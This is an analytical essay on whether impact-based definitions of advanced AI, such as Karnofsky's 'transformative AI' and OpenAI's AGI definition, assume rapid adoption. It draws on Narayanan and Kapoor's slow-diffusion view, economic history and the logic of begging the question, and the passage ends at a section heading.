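# Do impact-based definitions of advanced AI assume that it will spread quickly?

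## Two ways of thinking about advanced AI: by its effects and by its spread

Impact-based definitions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) classify a system or technology by its effects on the world, while other definitions use its capabilities or how it works inside. The best-known impact-based term is "transformative AI", which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy introduced in 2016 for AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers have since used this and related terms to forecast when such AI will arrive and to argue about how dangerous it might be.

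Another group of writers starts from how technologies spread. Economists call this spread diffusion and include in it the changes in work, organisation and law that make a technology productive. On the slow-diffusion view, AI's large effects will take decades because people and institutions change slowly, however fast laboratory research advances. The best-known recent statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. People who hold the slow-diffusion view often complain that impact-based definitions take rapid adoption for granted. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how the definitions are worded and how people use them in arguments about risk.

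### Three kinds of definition

Some definitions are based on a system's inner workings. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019), a survey of experts, defined a "broadly capable" system as a single algorithm usable for a wide variety of tasks. Because the definition requires a single algorithm, a firm that covered the same tasks with five hundred specialised programs would not own a broadly capable system, however well the programs performed.

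Other definitions are based on test performance. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a milestone that is easy to judge but not very informative. They make the same complaint about the bar exam, because lawyers spend their time on other tasks. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on that exam.

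A definition by effects does not specify how the AI is designed or how it scores on tests. For their survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and they explicitly counted a collection of narrow systems that had that result.

Definitions of advanced AI often mix several kinds of criteria. One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a unified system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. "Unified" describes the system's make-up and "can perform" describes its abilities, but "economically valuable" depends on the state of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the set of tasks that meet the definition therefore changes over time. Once machines do a task cheaply, its value drops and people shift to other work.

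The kinds of definition differ most clearly in unusual cases. A program that answered every exam question correctly but was never used would meet a test-based definition without changing anything. Five hundred specialised programs might take over more than half the work in a country without amounting to a "broadly capable" system.

### Why some writers turned to effects

Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Open Philanthropy was planning to make potential risks from advanced AI a major priority. He wanted a name for the kind of AI most relevant to that priority. A funder concerned with consequences has no special reason to care whether a system thinks like a person or matches people at everything they do.

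*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) explains the appeal of defining advanced AI by its effects. Terms such as "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" assume what the system must be like. "Transformative AI" makes no such broad assumption, so it can include systems that change society profoundly but lack many human abilities. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast and lists some of the routes by which the effects might arrive: the global economy, state power and international security.

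Defining advanced AI by its effects made the definition more relevant but less precise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

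Another drawback of defining advanced AI by its effects is that predicting when it will arrive requires some view about how it will spread, even if the definition never mentions diffusion. A researcher can test in a laboratory whether a system passes an exam, but whether AI replaces half of all human work depends on employers, customers, regulators and courts as well as on the system.

### AI as normal technology

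The word "normal" has caused much confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI is minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, the same yardstick Karnofsky uses. The two sides may therefore be closer on the size of AI's effects than their vocabulary suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do reject treating AI as something like a separate species, an autonomous agent that decides its own future. In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed what they were arguing against.

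Their position has an economic part, which is the slow-diffusion view, and a safety part, which holds that people can keep control of very capable AI. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the environment, and they think that people can limit a capable system's power through the access and authority they give it. They also favour policies that make society resilient over drastic restrictions on AI development. The guide notes that the arguments for the two parts overlap very little, and that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. For example, somebody might agree that AI will take forty years to remake the economy and still think that it will be hard to control.

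In the economic argument, AI goes through four stages on its way from the laboratory to society. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a measure for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | "Uplift" studies, which try a product out with professionals in realistic conditions |
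| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation of organisations, laws and norms | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

The essay calls the first stage invention and the second innovation. Paul Ohm (2026) gives an example from law in a review for *Jotwell*. Building the next language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool in large numbers is diffusion. A good benchmark score is evidence only about invention. Society feels the large effects of a capability some time after the capability exists, and the argument is about how long that lag will be.

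Narayanan and Kapoor think that something slows every stage. One thing that slows research on methods is intellectual fashion. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade it has concentrated on one design, the transformer. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Computing hardware and its cost also slow research. But they say that their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

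Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and the data from those drives improved the cars further. This took them more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round. Developers may also have to repeat the learning in each sector, and for complex tasks in each organisation, because much of what an organisation knows is tacit and has never been written down.

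The speed of early adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. Even if a company releases a free product online overnight, users still need time to rework their routines around it and to learn where it goes wrong.

Electricity is the standard example of the last stage. The economist Paul David showed that electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This required new ways of organising work, controlling processes, hiring and training, which firms in many industries had to discover by experiment. Some adaptation also needs collective action, which makes its timing hard to predict at all. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on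 mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

Caution slows adoption further where the stakes are high. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about fifty applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, for example by estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old types of statistical models. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

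### Why decades, and who disagrees

Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of decades on history. Use improves a product, which attracts more users. With electricity, computers and the internet, this loop ran for several decades, and they expect the same of AI. These precedents are few, and a critic can argue that AI differs from them in an important way, so the estimate depends heavily on their explanation of what limits AI's impact. In the guide, they argue that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, in regulation, institutions and the difficulty of coordinating people, and that no improvement in the system's design will remove them. The essay adds a limit on gaining new knowledge. Testing a drug or an economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone scale up at will.

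AI adoption has been fastest in software engineering, which Narayanan regards as evidence for his side. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion, he said that AI already writes most code while the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He explained that writing code is perhaps a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes checking the software, fitting it into a customer's systems and taking responsibility when it fails. Mounk replied that later systems, or firms organised around AI from the start, might take over those parts within ten years. The employment figures cannot rule that out, since they cover only today's systems and firms.

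Mounk's reply is close to the main argument for fast diffusion. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises that argument, commercial and geopolitical competition would push everyone to adopt a highly capable system, which might adapt itself to the organisation it works in, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. Electricity, by contrast, did not help factory owners redesign their factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists.

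Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves said when their view might fail. The guide claimed in September 2025 that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, but acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made this qualification part of the main claim, saying that the framework is correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

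### Deployment, adoption and diffusion

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from using one word for several events. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads patients' records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The supplier and the hospital have deployed the system once the supplier switches it on and doctors can see its warnings. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use it, and doctors on some wards may act on the warnings while those on others dismiss them. Diffusion is the larger process in which use spreads across wards and hospitals, nurses reorganise their rounds around the alerts, and courts settle who is liable when the system misses a case. Most of the lives that such a system could save depend on diffusion.

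An AI tool can be deployed without bringing the expected benefit. The health-software company Epic offered a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had drawn on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide.

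Deploying a new capability in a general-purpose chatbot takes almost no time, since a company can offer it to hundreds of millions of people on the day of release. The guide says this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It criticizes people who count access as use, or who count all use alike. For example, a survey that finds most doctors "using AI" includes those who only have it transcribe their dictated notes. Deployment can also happen with hardly any diffusion, as when a developer's own staff use a new system that nobody outside the company has used.

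These distinctions leave two questions about impact-based definitions. The first is whether the definitions are neutral on speed, so that an AI could still count as transformative if its effects took sixty years to spread through the economy. The second is how gradual change would affect the arguments about AI risk that rely on these definitions.

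## What the critics object to, and when a definition begs the question

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct criticism of an impact-based definition targets OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's properties and effects will not change suddenly at any particular level of capability. They add that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

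Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which many people take as the model for it. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because its use quickly affected the war and world politics. But they expect people to disagree about whether anyone has built AGI, and they expect it to have no immediate effect on the world. They are uncertain whether it will transform the economy even in the long term.

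### The objection to OpenAI's definition

Narayanan and Kapoor study AI's effects, so they call OpenAI's definition "potentially very useful". If AI outperformed all humans at most economically valuable work, they say, it would unquestionably matter. But they object that the definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether the definition is ever met depends at least as much on the further innovations people make, and on how far they choose to bring AI into their organisations, as on the system itself. They therefore call it a category error to test a system by itself in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

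Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI can outperform one without human help depends partly on whether society allows AI systems to run large medical experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, and they conclude that AI cannot do the job however capable it becomes. They concede that the example may be extreme, but they see similar bottlenecks in virtually every job.

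Human researchers cannot experiment on people at will either, which weakens the example. A defender of the definition could compare how many discoveries people and AI make under the same rules and ethics committees. The example then works only if society gives AI less freedom than it gives people. That is quite likely, and no laboratory test could reveal it, so a more modest version of the point still holds.

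Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more broadly in the essay that people can meaningfully decide whether a system is AGI only in retrospect. They reason that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, but those effects depend on how people design the environment the system works in, which nobody has settled on the day a company releases it. Until AI has spread everywhere, they add, nobody will know whether a system could automate real work even in theory, because no test can imitate real workplaces convincingly enough. They consider impact-based definitions useless in practice because such definitions give no way to anticipate where the slow process of diffusion will end.

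This depends partly on how one reads "outperform". One car can outperform another even when both are parked, and in that sense OpenAI's definition describes an ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, seems to read it this way in its overview *AGI*. It quotes the charter among definitions that compare AI with human abilities, and separately lists definitions based on economic effects, such as one that requires AI to generate $100 billion in profits. Narayanan and Kapoor take "outperform" to describe what happens in workplaces, and the charge of a category error is convincing only on their reading. Real work is hard to imitate on either reading, but this is a matter of degree, since a trial in a few real law firms would provide a good deal of evidence long before AI had spread everywhere.

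### Why this is not a charge of circularity

None of these objections is that the definition assumes rapid adoption. The claim about retrospect even suggests that it doesn't, because if people can apply a definition only after AI has spread, the definition is compatible with any speed of spreading. A historian could decide in 2090 that a system released in 2030 had been AGI without assuming anything about how fast it spread.

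Forecasters can still assume a speed, since the date they predict for AGI in this sense depends on how fast AI spreads. A forecaster who supports the date only with test scores has given no evidence for that speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to assumptions of speed in particular claims and policies, such as the US restrictions on exporting the hardware needed to develop AI. Supporters of the restrictions admit that these will widen America's lead over China by no more than a few months. A few months might matter a great deal if AI's effects come soon after its development, but very little if the effects take decades. The case for the restrictions therefore depends on an assumption about speed, whichever definition of AGI its supporters prefer.

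The critics have another objection that is easy to confuse with this one. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they call the rejection of technological determinism one of their core premises. They mean that the effects of cars or social media came from complicated interactions between technology and people, and nobody could have predicted them from the technology alone. The phrase "AI that brings about a transformation" might then credit AI with a change that also required new laws, firms and habits. In the essay on AGI, they say the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution if inventing steam power had been enough. This objection is about what causes a transformation, so it would apply equally to a fast one.

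The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are more scornful about sudden change. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace the debate about AGI to 1990s science fiction and its "Singularity", a moment when superintelligent machines would rapidly transform human life. In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and has been much messier than anyone could have known. They also use the phrase "category error", but for the mistake of regarding large AI models as agents in the making. They instead compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also summarise large amounts of information and reorganise relations between people.

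A story from Farrell and Shalizi shows what worries the critics. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them spoke to a person close to DOGE, which later made deep cuts to the US federal government. He asked whether firing large numbers of expert employees would endanger national security. The person answered that it did not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of these positions anyway. The person went directly from the arrival of AGI to the end of the jobs, without saying how government offices would come to use it.

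Neither pair of writers accuses impact-based definitions of circularity in so many words. The charge is a reconstruction, which turns a doubt about speed into an objection about logic. It is aimed at reasoning like this:

1. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
2. A laboratory will build transformative AI by 2030.
3. Therefore society will undergo a change on that scale soon after 2030.

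Someone who expects slow diffusion will ask for evidence for the second line. If the only evidence is that AI systems are getting better at tests, they can object that the tests support only a claim about capability, and that calling the systems "transformative" assumes the rest. Whether this objection is right depends on what counts as begging the question.

### What it means to beg the question

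In philosophy, begging the question is a fault in arguments that Aristotle identified. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, finds two accounts of it in Aristotle. In the first, a speaker has to prove something to a listener who doubts it, and begs the question by using a premise that the listener could accept only by relying on the conclusion. The second is based on the order in which people come to know things. A proof's premises should be better known than its conclusion, and an argument that begs the question violates this order.

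An argument can beg the question and still be logically valid. In Walton's example, Kyle doubts that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand and asks Paris to prove it. She replies that it is in New Zealand because it is in New Zealand. If her premise is true, her conclusion must be true, but she has given Kyle no reason to believe either. A change of wording usually disguises the repetition. In a classic example from the logician Richard Whately, somebody argues that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interests for everyone to have unlimited liberty to express their sentiments.

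Walton also recognises a kind of circle in which the premise and the conclusion are different claims but the premise depends on the conclusion for support. This is the likelier fault in arguments about AI, since few people would argue that transformative AI will transform society because it will be transformative. For example, someone might believe that a laboratory will build transformative AI by 2030 mainly because she already expects an upheaval at about that time, and then cite the forecast as evidence for the upheaval.

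Philosophers disagree about whether begging the question is a fault in an argument's claims or in the person who makes the argument. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, compares the two positions. On the objective account, which John Biro developed, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first believing the conclusion. On the subjective account, whether it does depends on the arguer's own reasons. Ritola reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's 1999 version, which distinguishes an argument, meaning a set of premises and a conclusion, from the uses people make of it. On this version, a person's argument begs the question if her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion or on her reason for believing the conclusion.

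One of Ritola's examples shows why begging the question might depend on who is arguing. Somebody argues that Jones is a man who has never married, and so Jones is a bachelor. This is a good argument if the speaker learned about Jones from the municipal registers. But it is circular if the speaker once guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and later forgot the guess. Ritola also wants to keep the objective account, because he thinks that some premises cannot support some conclusions, whoever uses them.

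On the subjective account, the argument about 2030 begs the question for some people and not for others. A forecaster who has studied how quickly firms adopt software, and has reasons to think AI will spread faster, can support the second line without relying on the conclusion. The argument begs the question for someone who believes that line only because a huge change seems to be on its way.

On the objective account, the retrospective objection can also be used against an argument that relies on the definition. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell whether a system is transformative until its effects have arrived. Then nobody could know the premise of "this system is transformative AI, so it will transform the economy" before knowing the conclusion. That would be a flaw in the argument and wouldn't require changing the definition. A forecaster can avoid the circularity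 by supporting the premise indirectly, with evidence about what the system can do and how people will adopt it. But that evidence alone would then support the conclusion, and the label "transformative AI" would add nothing to it.

Walton (1991) analysed begging the question as a tactic for evading a legitimate burden of proof, and this is perhaps the most useful way to think about the dispute over AI. Someone who predicts a rapid transformation needs evidence about adoption as well as capability. If their definition of advanced AI already includes the transformation, they can easily overlook the need for evidence about adoption, even if they don't mean to evade it.

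### Stipulated meanings and loaded words

An impact-based definition cannot itself beg the question, because it is stipulative. It lays down what a term will mean, so it cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are rational by definition, but nobody can learn from the definition whether any exist. Likewise, transformative AI changes the world by definition, but that doesn't settle whether or when such AI will exist.

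People can still criticise a stipulated definition as vague or unhelpful, and much of the argument about impact-based definitions is of this kind. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* defends transformative AI as a "useful key milestone" because it directs attention to AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such milestones because nobody can tell when AI has reached them. The two sides could agree on all the facts about AI adoption and still disagree about whether the term is useful.

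Philosophers also hold that a stipulation should not enable anyone to establish new facts about, say, the moon. Logicians call the exact version of this requirement conservativeness. If a sentence does not contain the new term but can be proved with the help of its definition, it must also be provable without that definition. The sentence "the economy will change as much in the 2030s as it did in the industrial revolution" does not contain the term "transformative AI". If the term helps somebody prove it, there must also be a proof without the term, and readers can check that proof to see whether a premise about speed is missing.

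A definition can also cause trouble when people start using the defined term as a name. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People introduced the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, but the name refers to a particular man, who could have lived without killing anyone. The same could happen to "transformative AI" if people begin to use it as a name for the systems that AI companies now plan to build. It would then be an open question whether transformative AI will transform anything. An argument is flawed if it uses the term as a name to claim that such systems will arrive soon, then relies on the definition to claim that they are bound to change the world.

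The feelings that a word arouses can mislead people too. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term "persuasive definition" for definitions that exploit these feelings. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1998) quotes his description of them as giving a familiar word a new conceptual meaning while leaving its emotive meaning much as it was. For example, someone who defines "culture" as originality may lead others to admire original people who have read nothing. *Definition (4)*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Stevenson's further point that people may use such definitions unconsciously to redirect attitudes.

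"AGI" is open to this treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the leaders of AI companies have loudly promised AGI within a few years and have enormous incentives to declare that they have built it. A company could keep such a promise by choosing an easy definition, such as one that requires only good exam results. Investors and governments would still associate the word with sudden upheaval, even though the definition gave them no reason to. "Transformative AI" is a newer and drier term, but the comparison with a revolution may suggest speed to people who think of political revolutions. The industrial revolution took decades, with annual growth averaging less than 3%. A term can also reassure people too much, as "normal technology" might if a reader did not know that it covers electricity.

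### Three tests

The philosophy suggests three questions to ask about any impact-based definition.

1. The entailment test: does satisfying the definition entail fast adoption?
2. The advance-use test: can people apply the definition in advance without a premise about adoption?
3. The substitution test: if the definition replaces the term in a risk argument, does the argument still need a separate premise about speed?

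Medicine provides a harmless example. Let a "revolutionary medicine" be one that halves the number of deaths from some disease.

To apply the entailment test, we look for a slow case that satisfies the definition. Suppose a regulator approves a medicine in 2030, but doctors distrust it, insurers refuse for years to pay for it, and deaths do not halve until 2070. The medicine is still revolutionary, so the definition does not entail fast adoption. A definition that required deaths to halve within five years of approval would entail it. A definition that mentions no period might also entail it. For example, if a revolutionary medicine had to end an epidemic that would die out by itself in three years, only a medicine that reached patients within those three years could qualify.

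To apply the advance-use test, suppose a trial finds that the medicine reduces patients' risk of death by 60%. If the patients who take it are otherwise like those who do not, deaths across the country will fall by 60% multiplied by the share of patients who take it. For deaths to fall by half, five patients in six must take it (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). A researcher who calls the medicine revolutionary because of the trial is therefore assuming that at least five sixths of patients will eventually take it. This is an assumption about how widely the medicine will spread, not how fast. If she predicts that the medicine will have proved revolutionary by 2035, she is also assuming that at least five sixths of patients will be taking it by then.

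She could avoid both assumptions by defining a revolutionary medicine as one that would halve deaths if every patient took it. The trial alone would then show that this medicine qualifies. But a medicine that stayed in a warehouse could also qualify, because the new definition describes only what the medicine can do. Anyone who wants to conclude that deaths will fall still has to add the premise about adoption.

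To apply the substitution test, suppose an adviser tells a pension fund that regulators will approve a revolutionary medicine next year, so the fund must expect many more pensioners within five years. If we replace the term with its original definition, his premise is that regulators will approve a medicine next year that will at some time halve deaths from the disease. This does not imply that deaths will fall within five years. He also needs the premise that most patients will be taking the medicine by then. If he has excellent evidence for that, such as large orders from hospitals, he has not begged the question. If he thinks the word "revolutionary" makes such evidence unnecessary, he has assumed what a client who expects hospitals to be slow to adopt it would dispute.

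He gains nothing by writing the five years into the definition. He would no longer need a separate premise about speed, but he would have to show that the medicine awaiting approval will halve deaths within five years, which requires the same evidence from hospitals. Other arguments about the medicine do not depend on speed. If it might cause a rare illness twenty years after treatment, the regulator has a reason to plan long-term monitoring before the first sale, even if sales grow slowly.

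OpenAI's definition has no time limit, so AI that took sixty years to outperform people at most valuable work would satisfy it. Whether people can apply the definition before AI is widely used depends on what "outperform" means. If it refers to what AI is able to do, a realistic enough trial could test that without assuming anything about adoption, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could arrange one. If it refers to what happens in workplaces, anyone who applies the definition early has to predict adoption.

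The substitution test shows the flaw in the answer Farrell and Shalizi heard about government jobs. Suppose the speaker was using OpenAI's definition. If he meant that AI would be able to outperform people by 2026, his answer lacks a premise about how soon government offices would use it. If he meant that AI would actually be doing most valuable work better than people by 2026, the job losses follow more easily, but his prediction already includes very fast adoption, for which he gave no evidence.

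## Definitions by the size of the effect

Karnofsky arrived at his definition of transformative AI by asking how important a cause could be. Open Philanthropy judged importance by how many people something affects and how deeply, so he asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which in his view brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".

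He then gave a rough definition, which is the famous one, and a detailed definition, which lists three kinds of AI. Some items on the list describe what AI can do, and others describe its effects. Most of the trouble over speed comes from switching between the two definitions.

### The rough definition

According to the rough definition, transformative AI "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The words in brackets indicate that the comparison is about significance. Only the verb "precipitates" might suggest speed, since it often means bringing something on suddenly, but something that starts suddenly can go on for a long time. The assassination in Sarajevo, for example, precipitated a war that lasted four years.

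Karnofsky hedges when he mentions how fast the economy would change. He suggests that AI might outperform people in a wide range of jobs and so transform the economy fundamentally "(and possibly quickly)". Since he adds "possibly", he seems to count slow transformations too. He also imagines AI that contributes to science and so causes an unexpected acceleration in the development of some other technology. People would then invent that technology faster, but they might still take decades to adopt it.

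People who use the term "transformative AI" don't always mean effects of the same size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some writers mean changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something as drastic as the agricultural or industrial revolution. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* mentions still milder uses of the term, which cover effects that AI already has. To show how large a change Open Philanthropy meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, on which the industrial revolution made far more difference than the Black Death or the two world wars. So two people who both expect transformative AI by 2035 may disagree greatly about how large the change will be, apart from any disagreement about its speed.

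### The pace of the industrial revolution

The industrial revolution was slow by the standards of current AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think it was remarkable for how long growth continued, since an economy growing at less than 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that later inventions such as electricity, modern medicine and computers changed the world, but the trend growth rate of output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. The agricultural revolution was even slower, taking thousands of years to spread.

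Many British workers waited a long time to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. Steam power was a general purpose technology, one useful across much of the economy. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) describes a classic debate about how quickly such technologies take effect. He reports the economist Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose early in the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

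Whether a change looks like a revolution also depends on what people measure. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and economic growth, one speaker points out that electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed material life, yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. These changes are hardly noticeable on a growth chart.

Narayanan can therefore predict in his slides, without contradiction, that AI's "transformative effects" will unfold over decades. But the comparison also allows for a fast transition. In the Asterisk debate, Tamay Besiroglu argues that standard growth models predict a very large acceleration, at least for a while, if AI becomes a suitable substitute for human labour. Steam engines and computers replaced people at particular tasks, so he can accept the whole history of slow growth and still expect AI to be different.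 He needs this argument about AI and economics because the definition doesn't imply a fast transition.

Some readers have nevertheless added speed to the definition. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) credit Karnofsky with the condition that the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but the 2016 post they cite contains no such condition. The critics' complaint is justified against their version, since AI that took as long as steam to transform the economy would not count as transformative. An economist who uses this version might call transformative AI unlikely because firms change slowly, while a reader of Karnofsky's own text calls it likely, even if the two agree about every fact. Yet even this version allows a fairly slow transition. Historians often date the industrial revolution from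 about 1760 to 1840, so a transition of twenty or thirty years would be much shorter but still slow enough to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### The detailed definition

Karnofsky gave the detailed definition because the rough one leaves so much to judgement. AI counts as transformative under the detailed definition if it fits at least one of three descriptions, here called the scientist clause, the jobs clause and the surveillance clause.

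The scientist clause covers AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition on the required scale. The clause therefore combines an ability of the AI with an effect of the other technology. Suppose AI could design a cheap fusion reactor by itself in 2032, but power companies build so few at first that cheap electricity transforms the economy only in the 2080s. The AI would satisfy the clause, because "ultimately" allows any delay. But nobody could know this in 2032, because fusion would not yet be widely credited with the transition.

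Karnofsky adds that the AI need not actually work alone, because scientists might make faster progress with its help than it could make unaided. He expects AI with such abilities to speed up the relevant research dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would matter as much as it seems, since they don't think producing new findings is the bottleneck in scientific progress.

The jobs clause is different because it mentions only ability and price, not a transition. It covers AI that could perform, unaided, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages that year, at a cost in the same range as employing people. Fixing the year is sensible, because otherwise the list of valuable tasks would shift as machines took them over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this problem with a definition by the investor Vinod Khosla,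 which requires AI to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They note that people have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that humans performed in 1800.

That example also shows that a fixed list of tasks implies little about speed. An observer in 1800 who predicted that machines would be able to do most of the work people did then, with enormous consequences, would have been right. But the machines came over two centuries, and people found other jobs.

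Karnofsky's condition on cost leaves out the cost of switching. Suppose ten clerks cost an insurer $500,000 a year, and an AI system can do their work for $450,000. The system is cheap enough to meet the jobs clause. But if the insurer must first spend $1 million on new procedures, training and legal advice, it will need twenty years to recover that and will probably keep the clerks. If the system costs $50,000 a year, the insurer will recover the $1 million in a little over two years. Very cheap AI may therefore spread much faster than AI that barely meets the condition.

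The surveillance clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and other AI-centred technology that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on the required scale. Whether the technology is "advanced enough" is judged only by its effect, though the phrase sounds like it describes an ability. Karnofsky writes that whether surveillance counted would depend on "how it played out". The same software might sit unused in one country and keep a dictator in power for fifty years in another.

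Surveillance software could also spread without persuading millions of firms, since one government could buy it and impose it on a whole population. But even this takes time, and AI research might advance faster. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* argues against focusing only on artificial general intelligence, but discusses beliefs that would justify that focus. One is that progress will be too fast for other potentially transformative technologies to develop and spread first. This belief still relies on an estimate of diffusion, namely that most of it won't happen in time.

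### From ability to effect

Karnofsky warns that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thinks that anything that meets the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one. This is unsurprising for the scientist and surveillance clauses, which already require the transition. The jobs clause doesn't, so it also needs a claim about diffusion: that an AI system able to do most jobs would be used widely enough to transform the economy.

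Karnofsky's first reason is that AI able to do most jobs would likely be enough for a major economic transformation. That is plausible, but it assumes that enough employers would use the AI. His second reason is that AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some fields, and so would probably satisfy one of the other clauses too. But those clauses require a transition, so superhuman ability is not enough to satisfy them if nobody builds the reactors or installs the cameras.

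He needs only the fairly weak premise that people will eventually use such AI widely enough, with no deadline. Many supporters of the slow-diffusion view could accept that. Narayanan and Kapoor have been inconsistent about it, or perhaps have changed their emphasis. In their essay on AGI, they called even the long-term transformation of the economy uncertain, but Narayanan's 2026 keynote put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

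The effect also might not amount to another industrial revolution, even if every employer adopted the AI at once. Take a simple economy in which half of all working time goes to tasks that AI can do, half goes to tasks that it can't, and people need the results in fixed proportions. If AI does its half for free and everyone moves to the other half, output doubles. At 2% growth a year, output doubles in 35 years anyway. So AI that only just met the 50% threshold might bring one generation's worth of growth, which is still a large gain.

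Real economies are more flexible than this because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap. AI that could do half of all work would also probably soon be able to do more. Karnofsky's "quite likely" is reasonable if one expects both, but it includes a prediction about further progress as well as one about adoption.

### "If deployed widely"

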